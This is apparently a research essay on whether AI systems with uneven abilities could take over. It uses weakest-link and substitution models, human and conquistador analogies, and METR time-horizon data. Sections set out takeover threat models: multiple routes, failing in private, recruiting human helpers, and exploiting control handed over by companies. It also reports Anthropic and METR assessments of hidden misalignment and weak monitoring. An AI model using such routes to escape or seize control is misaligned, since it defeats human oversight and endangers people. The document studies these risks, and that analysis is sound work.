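Greenblatt and Reed disagree mainly about how much of the work of closing a gap can happen inside a data centre. A simple formula shows what hangs on it. Suppose that a gap would take T years to close at the ordinary pace, that a share w of that time goes on gathering experience in the outside world, and that AI speeds up the rest by a factor of s. The gap then closes in

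T × ((1 − w)/s + w) years.

For a gap that would ordinarily take five years:

| Share that waits for the world (w) | Research twice as fast | 4.5 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | 1.1 years | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 2.8 years | 1.5 years | 6 to 7 months |
| 50% | 3.8 years | 3.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 90% | 4.8 years | 4.6 years | 4.5 years |

The first column of results uses METR's estimate of the current speed-up, and the second uses the middle of Greenblatt's forecast. If Reed is right that gaining experience takes most of the time, even a hundredfold speed-up hardly helps. If he is wrong, the gap closes in about a year under Greenblatt's forecast.

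Better learning changes the calculation more than faster research does. If a new system needed only a tenth as much experience to learn the same thing, the gap would close in about seven months instead of 4.6 years, even with w at 90% and research 4.5 times as fast. The board-game result therefore weakens Reed's argument more than any of the figures on research speed do. His argument remains strong where experience can't be gained faster, as with a business strategy that takes three years to succeed or fail.

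The share that has to wait also differs between weak spots:

| Weak spot | Could a lab train it without the outside world? |
|---|---|
| Reading pictures | Mostly, using generated images whose contents the software already knows |
| Noticing its own mistakes | Largely, by planting errors and rewarding the system for finding them |
| Learning from experience | Largely, using many unfamiliar games and tasks |
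| Choosing what to research | Partly, since small experiments are cheap but large ones are few |
| Resisting deception | Partly, since other AI systems can attack it but people may think of different tricks |
| Handling objects | Partly, since simulators leave out much of what goes wrong in a real workshop |
| Dealing with particular people and institutions | Hardly, since their reactions are what the system has to learn |

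Greenblatt thinks companies may already train models to find bugs planted in training code, which would be a narrow version of the second row. Unnoticed mistakes and failure to learn, the weaknesses that do most to ruin long plans, are among those a lab could work on by itself. Reed's argument is stronger for the last two rows, where an AI system would need workshops to practise in and people willing to deal with it.

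## Must an AI be good at everything to take over?

The gaps a lab would find hardest to close from inside a data centre are in handling objects and in dealing with particular people and institutions. If an AI system stayed mediocre at both but became far better than any person at research and engineering, whether it could take over would depend on how the necessary abilities combine. The weakest ability sets the limit if strength in one can't make up for weakness in another, but the system's strengths matter more if it can. Economists have modelled both cases to explain why some firms and countries produce so much more than others.

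### Abilities as links in a chain

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because the temperature at launch made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name for a theory of production in which a mistake at any one task can ruin the product. He gives each worker a skill q, which is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's part of the job on average. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of making the product worthless. Expected output is then proportional to

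q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

The same formula fits a plan that needs n abilities, if each q is the chance that one of them is good enough when the plan needs it. With eight abilities at 99%, the chance that all of them are good enough is 0.99⁸, or 92%. If one of the eight is only 20%, that chance drops to 0.99⁷ × 0.2, just under 19%. Making the other seven perfect would raise it only to 20%, while improving the weak one from 20% to 30% would raise it to 28%.

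Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks don't add up to one good one. This assumption matters for AI because software is easy to copy. If it holds, even a million copies of a system that negotiates badly couldn't replace one good negotiator.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a more flexible formula to study how AI might affect economic growth. Total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task and on a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another:

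Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

Suppose two tasks have outputs of 100 and 1. If σ is 0.5, the total is 0.99, and raising the stronger task's output a hundredfold, to 10,000, increases the total only to 0.9999. If σ is 2, the total is 121, and the same improvement increases the total to 10,201. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, so total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task.

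Nobody has measured σ for a takeover, and its units would be hard to define. But much of the disagreement can be expressed as different estimates of σ. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the dispute over AI and growth largely to economists' belief that weak links are a serious constraint.

### Several routes to one goal

Kremer mentions the opposite case too. An airliner carries a second pilot in case the first can't fly, so the flight is safe as long as either of them is competent. In general, if a goal has several independent routes with chances r₁, r₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is

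1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ).

If a system has three independent routes to takeover, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. With ten routes at 10% each, it is about 65%. A system could therefore be more likely than not to succeed even if each route would probably fail. Adding a route that can't work doesn't lower the system's chance of success, whereas a plan that needs every step to work will fail if one step can't.

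In plenty of work, one weak part doesn't ruin the whole. Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* divides the economy into jobs that follow Kremer's theory and "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers get as much done as one excellent one. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* describes a "superstar effect", where parts replace one another so easily that the total depends mostly on the best of them. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) gives the example of research whose results are easy to check. One correct proof settles a question no matter how many attempts failed before it, so only the best attempt counts. The worst attempt is the one that counts when a single failure can be catastrophic.

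### What decides between the two models

Most real plans combine essential tasks with a choice of how to do them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, but there can be many ways of doing it. A farmer has to till the soil, for example, but can do so by hand, with an ox and a plough, or with a satellite-guided tractor.

In the example with eight abilities, suppose the system has two other ways of getting the weak part done, each with a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one of the three ways works is then 80%, and the plan's overall chance of success rises from 19% to 75%. Judging such a system requires knowing how good the best available workaround is for each weakness, as well as how bad the weakness is.

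That calculation assumes that the routes fail independently, which they won't if they all rely on the same weak ability. If each of the three 30% routes consists of a shared step that works half the time and a separate part that works 60% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or 47% instead of 66%. Adding more routes could never raise it above 50%. Unlike reading a clock face, planning and noticing one's own mistakes are shared steps, since nearly every route to power would require them.

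The formula for routes also assumes that the system can try another route after one fails. Suppose it tries the three routes in turn, and each failure has a 50% chance of ending the whole attempt because people notice and respond. Its overall chance of success falls from 66% to 44%. If each failure has a 90% chance of ending the attempt, the overall chance is 32%, hardly better than with one route. Substitution therefore works much better when a system can fail in private, such as when it tests a design in simulation, than when failure reveals its goal.

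How often people notice an AI's failures depends on how competent and careful they are. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that most stories about AI takeover involve a brilliant AI because they assume reasonably competent defenders. If institutions ignore warnings or switch off safeguards to save money, systems only slightly above human level might be enough. In the model, if people overlook half of the system's failures at its weak ability, and those failures do it no harm, the 20% rises to 60% and the whole plan's chance of success rises from 19% to 56%. The essay acknowledges that a full takeover may still require significantly superhuman competence.

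### The case that research skill would be enough

Greenblatt gave the best-known recent argument for substitution in his debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He expects AI's skills to carry over to politics and business, but thinks a takeover wouldn't require that. AI systems that were extremely good at designing chips, building chip factories, designing and operating robots, and doing AI research could build far more computing power and develop AI for any fields where they still fell short. Patel compared this to someone arriving in the 18th century able to build steamships, telegraphs and machine guns, who wouldn't need to be good at parliamentary manoeuvring.

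Greenblatt's claim is about AI systems transforming the world, which is less than taking it over. He calls the result "pretty dangerous" because AI systems would be building most of the future economy through research that people struggled to follow.

The steamship comparison also leaves out the resources needed to build the ship. In the 18th century, a newcomer who knew how to design a steamship would still have had to persuade people to provide iron, a shipyard, a crew and money. An AI system would likewise need land, electricity and machinery that people control at first. In the takeover scenario that Greenblatt describes later in the debate, companies have already put AI systems in charge of much of their work, so the systems don't need the political skill to persuade people to give them access. Research skill is therefore most likely to be enough if people voluntarily hand over control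 of these resources, which they have good commercial reasons to do.

A system could also get help with whatever it does badly. Coey applies this to Kremer's model and finds that if an organisation can give each task to either a person or an AI, whichever is better at it, overall success is the product of the higher q for each task. In the example with eight abilities, having a person do the weak part correctly 90% of the time raises the overall success rate from 19% to 84%.

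Coey is writing about ordinary businesses, where people know whom they are working for, but an AI system acting against people's wishes would have fewer helpers to choose from. It could still use ordinary software for narrow tasks, and other companies' AI systems where their weak spots differ from its own, though all of them share some weak spots. It could also find people to help, as powerful people do for most of the skills they need. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* suggests that there would probably be little need for secret manipulation, since some people would help out of excitement, conviction or greed.

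Businesses may remove many of the obstacles themselves. Coey expects strong incentives to break messy jobs into separate tasks, and to devise new sequences of tasks in which AI is more reliable than people at every step. Companies would do this only to save money, but it would create a growing number of ways to get things done that avoid AI's weak spots, and a power-seeking system could use them too.

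Defenders can have weak links too. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but their productivity hasn't risen as much because they still have to decide what to compute. An attacker, however, may need to break only one link to stop the whole chain. If society depends on ten systems and each would withstand an attack 95% of the time, all ten survive only 60% of the time. An AI with a single superhuman skill, such as software engineering, could therefore do great harm in the wrong hands.

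However, an AI system could cause harm without gaining control. If it disabled something essential to the economy, it might also lose the electricity and spare parts it needs. To stay in power, it would be responsible for keeping many things working at once, and a failure in any one of them could end its control.

### The case that a specialist would still need people

Morris and colleagues make the weakest-link argument about AI directly. They suggest that a highly jagged system may be a specialist that can't carry out complicated plans across several fields and so depends on people to fill its gaps. They think this arguably makes it less likely to escape human control than a system with more even abilities. They argue that complex catastrophes rarely come from one narrow skill, because they take reasoning, programming and knowledge of the field together. They also think a system probably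 needs some minimum of memory or planning before any of its strengths can have much effect on the world.

They have no data on this and call for research. They also warn that a system with superhuman ability in one field and little common sense could cause accidents, or be easy to misuse, when it pursues a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences. They think such uneven systems might transform society well before AI becomes competent at everything, which is close to Greenblatt's view. So the specialist might be dangerous even if it couldn't take over.

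If an AI system needs people's help to take over, how much protection that provides depends partly on how often it has to ask. Anyone it asks might refuse, misunderstand the request or report it. If each request independently has a 10% chance of failing in one of these ways, a plan with one request has a 90% chance of avoiding these failures, and a plan with ten has a 35% chance.

The order of the steps an AI does badly matters as well as their number. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found that companies tend to use AI for runs of neighbouring steps, and use it less in jobs where the steps it could do are scattered. A takeover plan might have a similar problem. If five weak steps came in a row, the AI could hand them all to one human helper, but if they were spread through the plan, it would have to go back to people five times.

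Some work can't be divided up. Coey points out that in messy jobs one may have to hand over all the tasks together, including those the recipient does badly. Holding a political coalition together is probably such a job, because one conversation can call for a grasp of the details, a sense of what the other person fears, and a reputation for keeping promises. A system that had only the first couldn't easily hire someone to supply the other two.

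Reed expects even a brilliant planner to fail without practice. He predicts that a self-improved AI leaving the data centre would typically do as badly as he does at the board game Twilight Imperium, where the players he planned to ally with are conquering his home system by the second round.

Reed's forecast describes well what may happen to a plan made in isolation, but an AI whose plan fails may still recover by adapting, as successful people do. A system that had spent three years negotiating contracts and running warehouses would also have had much of the practice that Reed thinks is missing. His forecast is much more convincing for an AI that suddenly breaks out of a lab than for one that people already use widely.

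These arguments suggest that an AI system wouldn't have to be good at everything to take over. Tools, helpers or a different route could make up for most narrow weaknesses. But every route requires making a plan, noticing when it is failing, and changing it while others try to stop the system, and these abilities are much harder to replace. A helper could do some of this for the system, but if the helper did all of it, the helper would be in charge rather than the AI system.

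### How steady progress could bring sudden danger

If a takeover needs several abilities together, the last one to arrive matters more than one would expect from its own rate of improvement. The table shows how a plan's chance of success changes as one of eight necessary abilities improves. In the first two results columns, the plan uses this ability once, and in the third, the ability has to work ten times.

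| Success rate of the last ability | Used once, other seven at 60% | Used once, other seven at 99% | Used ten times, other seven at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% | 19% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 47% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 84% | 33% |
| 95% | 2.7% | 89% | 56% |
| 99% | 2.8% | 92% | 84% |

Progress on the last ability hardly matters while the other seven are mediocre, but once they are strong, the same progress makes an unlikely plan likely to succeed. In Kremer's formula generally, an improvement at one task is worth more when all the others are done better.

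Even so, the middle column of results rises only about as fast as the ability itself. The chance of success rises much faster when the plan needs the ability repeatedly. As the last ability goes from 80% to 99%, the chance of success in the final column goes from 10% to 84%. The average of the eight abilities goes only from 97% to 99%, so anyone who followed only the average would see little change.

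This effect doesn't require one ability to lag behind the others. If all eight abilities improved together and the plan used each once, the plan would have a 17% chance of succeeding with an 80% success rate at each ability, and a 92% chance with a 99% success rate at each.

Economic models of AI show a similar pattern. In Jones and Tonetti's most extreme simulation, growth accelerates for decades but doesn't explode until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Gans and Goldfarb find in *O-Ring Automation* that firms automate in jumps even when machines improve smoothly. Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that automating one task changes what a firm gains by automating the next, so the firm may automate a whole set of tasks together. If that happens, the people a specialist AI would have to ask for help could all disappear from a process at once.

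How sudden the change would be depends on the rate of progress. Going from 80% to 99% multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by about 25. If the ability followed Epoch AI's general index, with the slope of 0.2 used in the earlier example and progress of 14 points a year, that would take about 14 months. At the much slower pace of the ordinary written tasks in the MIT study, it would take about eight years. The arithmetic behind the threshold argument is therefore sound, but the argument is little help in estimating how much time people would have.

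Defenders benefit if an essential ability arrives late. While it is missing, any takeover attempt would probably fail, and researchers can study the abilities that have already become dangerous. But those abilities keep improving in the meantime. Coey makes a related point about judging AI by its worst ability. By the time a very jagged system's worst ability reaches human level, its average and best abilities will be far beyond that level. Coey therefore considers this way of judging AI closer to incautious than cautious, because the weakest ability provides the last warning.

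The argument also assumes that the system must have the missing ability itself. If a person or another AI system could supply it, the danger would begin when that help became available, which might be years before the system could pass any test of the ability on its own. To learn whether a gap protects anyone, testers would have to test the system with the tools and helpers it could realistically obtain.

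## What do uneven human abilities show about dominance?

Humans came to control most of the planet without being the best animals at everything. Birds that store food have exceptional memories, homing pigeons are expert navigators, and bees have complex systems of communication, as Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) note in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. If a species with uneven abilities can dominate all the others, perhaps an AI system with uneven abilities could dominate people.

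The human example refutes the claim that dominance requires being best at everything, but it doesn't show that every uneven set of abilities is enough. How far it applies to other sets depends on where humans are strong and where they are weak.

### A chimpanzee against nine students

The best-known case of an animal beating people at a mental task involves Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes a test in which five numerals appeared on a touchscreen for as little as 210 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to search the screen. White squares then covered the numerals, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in numerical order. Guessing would succeed once in 120 tries on average.

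Ayumu got about 79% of the trials right at 210 milliseconds, about the same as at 650. Nine university students got worse as the time got shorter, and none came close to him at 210 milliseconds. His mother, Ai, scored below the students' average.

But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, unlike the students. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise, and both matched him. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) report another experiment in which people scored 90% after training, compared with Ayumu's 80%. They also doubt that the task measures working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, because Ayumu may rely on a brief, camera-like image of the screen.

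Ayumu's performance is therefore poor evidence that humans have a permanent weakness. The students' low scores are more like GPT-5.6 Sol's on ARC-AGI-3, where the test conditions made a weakness look much bigger than it was.

### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann and colleagues made a much broader comparison. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as working out what a person was trying to do. The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks:

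| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a reward as containers swap places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children were no better than chimpanzees at physical tasks and were three times less likely to succeed with the stick, but they were much better at learning from a demonstration. A toddler's abilities would look very uneven if researchers used chimpanzees instead of people as the baseline.

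This pattern counts against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence, which would have put the children ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues favour the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans evolved special social skills which appear early in childhood and let children learn what their group already knows. They argue that language, mathematics and most other distinctively human abilities develop through those skills.

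The results allow other explanations. The children also beat the apes on three tasks about cause and effect, so humans might be specialised in understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. Most of the apes were also much older than the children. Read and colleagues describe a later study that compared children and apes at the same ages, from two to four. At two they were about level on physical tasks, but the children improved with age and the apes didn't. The children were ahead on social tasks throughout.

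Human abilities thus become somewhat more even during childhood, at least relative to those of apes. If the cultural intelligence hypothesis is right, early strength in social skills improves many other abilities, much as Bostrom expected of a system that was good at improving its own intelligence. But social skill alone can't be enough for dominance. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs, which are not a dominant species, do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones.

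### Why clever people starve

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that no human is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat. Its main example is Sir John Franklin's expedition to find the Northwest Passage. His two ships left Britain in 1845 with an extensive library and food for three years, and ice trapped them off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. According to *Franklin expedition lead exposure*, the remaining 105 men set out on foot in April 1848, and all died.

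The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for centuries. They made clothing from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and burned seal fat in soapstone lamps. To catch a seal, they waited at its breathing hole, sometimes for hours, until a bit of down moved, showing that the seal had come up to breathe. Franklin's men had the same kind of brain and about two years to learn, but they didn't acquire these skills. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik, and completed the passage.

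The comparison is imperfect because lead poisoning may have weakened Franklin's crew, and more than a hundred men needed far more food than a small Netsilik group. Boyd and colleagues describe a cleaner case, the Polar Inuit of Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, fish spears, and bows and arrows. The survivors remembered these tools but couldn't recreate them, and their numbers fell. About forty years later, visitors from Baffin Island brought the tools back, and the population grew again.

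People can even benefit from knowledge they don't understand. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible through a long process of soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* cites Henrich's point that small amounts of cyanide have no taste but do serious harm over time. A clever cook who skipped a step to save time would notice nothing wrong for years.

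AI systems have a version of the strength that mattered here, because they start with much of what people have written down and copies can share what they learn. But Franklin had a library too, and it didn't teach the skills he needed, which the Netsilik had. That supports Reed's argument that written records leave out most of what people do. Amundsen's success supports Greenblatt's reply that a fast learner can learn a job on arrival, although Amundsen had willing teachers.

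### Gifted people with ordinary weaknesses

Individual people also have uneven abilities, though scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Someone who does well on one test will probably do better than average on the others. Read and colleagues cite studies that link working memory to reasoning, reading and arithmetic.

The correlations are far from perfect, however. Suppose abilities follow a bell curve, every pair correlates at 0.5, and someone is in roughly the top 2% at one of them, two standard deviations above average. That person's expected score on any other ability is one standard deviation above average, and they have a 12% chance of scoring below average on it. Across ten other abilities, the chance that they are below average on at least one is about 55%.

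Even outstanding people usually have some mediocre abilities, but these don't necessarily keep them from power. Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Inca Empire, was illiterate (as a reader points out in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*), but other people could read for him.

### The conquistadors as a precedent

The talk grew out of a post for the research group AI Impacts. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, disputes the view that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He compares three campaigns by small European forces:

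| Leader | European soldiers | Target | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | about 500, later 1,000 | Aztec Empire, several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 | Inca Empire, larger still | Civil war, plague, Inca generals who changed sides |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | usually about 1,000 | Key ports around the Indian Ocean | Local allies, better ships, support from Portugal |

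Kokotajlo thinks that technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and gone home, even though they knew the country far better than the Spaniards did. He attributes the rest to strategic and diplomatic skill, which the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. They knew how to win allies, when they could break a promise, and what they could gain by kidnapping an emperor. But they knew little about the places they invaded, and sometimes fought one another during a campaign.

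Kokotajlo says he wrote the post after reading Wikipedia. Critics soon objected that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success. He added a caveat that such conquests might require a period of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three history books. One of his reasons for playing down disease is that plague had no part in Afonso's success.

That defence is weaker than it looks because Afonso captured only ports. According to StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of a book by political scientist Jason Sharman, western European powers built large land empires before 1800 only in the Americas, where disease was more decisive than military superiority. In Africa and Asia they mostly held small pieces of coast. Kokotajlo's three cases include no large conquest without an epidemic. In Kokotajlo's account, the Aztecs drove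 Cortés out of their capital before smallpox swept through the country, and he took the city only afterwards.

Historians also stress the allies. Publishers Weekly's review of Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives pursuing their own political aims. Kokotajlo puts native allies at 98% of Cortés's army, and in the talk he makes them the centre of his explanation. He says a military takeover is a diplomatic process of getting people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. On that reading, a few hundred Spaniards ended up leading a coalition that defeated millions of people, and they later betrayed their allies.

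The conquests were also slower than they first appear. The Spanish needed about forty years to complete their control of Peru. Readers of the talk add that in Mexico the Spanish didn't speak the local languages at first and governed through existing elites for a long time. We also can't work out the odds of success from three successes alone. When someone asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

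The conquistadors still show that a small group with serious gaps in its abilities can gain control over far more people, at least during a crisis, if others supply what it lacks. An AI system might do the same by advising one human faction against another, as Kokotajlo suggests. But if Kokotajlo is right that diplomacy was the conquistadors' decisive skill, their example is evidence against the idea that superhuman engineering would be enough. Diplomacy requires dealing with particular people and institutions, which is among the hardest skills to train in a data centre.

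### Where the human comparison fails

Humanity's rise was slow and unplanned. According to Boyd and colleagues, people left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and lived in almost every habitat on land by 5,000 years ago. Many groups must have died trying, as Franklin's did, without stopping the others. If each attempt to settle a new region had only a 10% chance of success and fifty groups tried over the centuries, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99.5%. A species can therefore spread even if most attempts fail. But if an AI system's first failed attempt alerted its opponents, it might not get many more chances.

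Other species also did not understand what was happening to them. Mammoths couldn't warn distant herds about spears or agree on a response. People defending themselves against AI could do both, and they could also learn from one another, the strength that Boyd and colleagues consider decisive. The conquistadors faced human opponents, who did adapt. After Manco Inca, a puppet ruler, rebelled, his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But people have to recognise a threat before they can resist it, and they may be slow to see one in systems they have put in charge of their own businesses.

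Human and chimpanzee weaknesses differ most in kind. A person who navigates worse than a pigeon can still make a plan, notice when it goes wrong and try something else. Chimpanzees seem to be limited in just these abilities. To crack a nut, the chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea have to put it on one stone and hit it with another. A quarter of them never learn to do this, though they watch others do it every day. They put the nut on a stone but hit it with a fist, or hit it with a stone but leave it on the ground.

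Read and colleagues think that these chimpanzees can hold only two things in mind at once, while the task requires three. Their estimate for chimpanzees in general is about two, compared with seven for adult humans. All the chimpanzees learn in the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire, where exposed tree roots serve as permanent anvils. Others have blamed the failures at Bossou on a poor grasp of physical forces, but Read and colleagues reply that the Taï chimpanzees would need to understand the same forces.

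If they are right, the root is a workaround for weak working memory, and it works only for this task. A chimpanzee would need a new workaround for every plan with more than two parts. Humans never had this weakness. It is much more like the AI weaknesses that matter most for a takeover, such as trouble with planning and unnoticed mistakes, than a poor sense of direction is.

Human history therefore gives little reason to feel safe when a model miscounts coffee mugs. It gives somewhat more reason to watch whether models can learn from others, carry out long plans and win allies. An AI system that was strong in all of these could dominate people as humans dominate other animals, even if it were worse than people at many other things.

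## How long could unreliability protect against a takeover?

In the summer of 2026, AI models' weakness at long, unsupervised work was probably still protecting people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July, rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend) as low. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

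Anthropic's own argument also starts with capabilities. The first of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do serious harm without anyone noticing. Later claims, some of them tentative, concern whether the models have hidden misalignment and whether Anthropic's precautions would contain it. For example, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe if a model had hidden misalignment across all its behaviour.

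METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic warns that its models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

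The protection lasts only while AI capabilities remain limited, and it also seems to be weakening. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic had rated the misalignment risk "very low" in its previous report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

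### Measuring progress on long tasks

The time horizon is the usual measure of how well AI copes with long tasks. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated how long a human expert takes to do each of a set of software and research tasks, had AI agents attempt the tasks, and fitted a curve relating an agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon, which Redwood used in its comparison, is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish or fail a two-hour task within ten minutes.

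Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time at about 197 days for the whole period, but 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons of about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, reportedly reached at least 16 hours.

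Sixteen hours is also about the longest time horizon that METR can measure reliably with its current tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or more, and the best models fail at few of the others. A strong model's estimated success rate therefore falls to 50% at task lengths for which there is hardly any data, so a few results or a change in the statistical method can move its horizon by hours. METR first reported 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and then corrected the figure to 12. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions (2026), METR calculated that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by another 10% to 15%.

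Stronger models have made the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model occasionally misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

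There is therefore no reliable figure for the end of 2026. If the horizon was 16 hours in April and kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about 64 hours by December, more than a week and a half of a person's work. But an agent would still fail half the time on tasks of that length.

### From an even chance to near certainty

How much longer would it take until an agent almost never failed at such a task? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple way to estimate this. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, again counted in a person's time. If its 50% horizon is T₅₀, its chance of completing a task of length t is

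2^(−t/T₅₀).

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so T₅₀ is the agent's half-life. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* gives one reason to expect a constant rate: small errors add up over the many steps of a long task, as they did in the twenty-step plan.

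To find the horizon for another success rate p, one solves the formula for t:

t = T₅₀ × log₂(1/p).

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, since log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32. The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it, since log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145. The agent with the hypothetical 64-hour horizon could therefore do tasks of just under an hour with 99% reliability.

For an agent to complete a task 99% of the time, its 50% horizon has to be 69 times as long as the task. The horizon must therefore double about 6.1 times after the agent first has an even chance of completing the task. That takes 24 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 43 months if it doubles every seven. If agents first had an even chance at a month-long project in mid-2027, they would reach 99% in mid-2029 at the faster pace and around the start of 2031 at the slower one.

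### The measured horizons are less tidy

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which can be used to check the formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes, close to the 15 or so that METR measured. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured only 27. METR's later analysis suggests that its 80% horizons may be about 20% too low, and possibly as much as 50%, but even the larger correction would raise the Opus 4.5 figure only to about 40 minutes.

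Ord has since changed his mind. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data in which agents fail most often early in a task and less often as they go on. The formula becomes

2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k),

where k is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it declines. Every model had a k significantly below 1, mostly around 0.6. Newer models failed less often throughout, but their k hardly changed. For Opus 4.5, a k of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, which is nearer to the measured 27 but still too long.

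With a k of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 64 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about three minutes. Going from 50% to 99% reliability on the same task would take 10.2 doublings (41 to 71 months) instead of 6.1. Ord warns that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", since the curve METR uses fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, a difference of more than four doublings.

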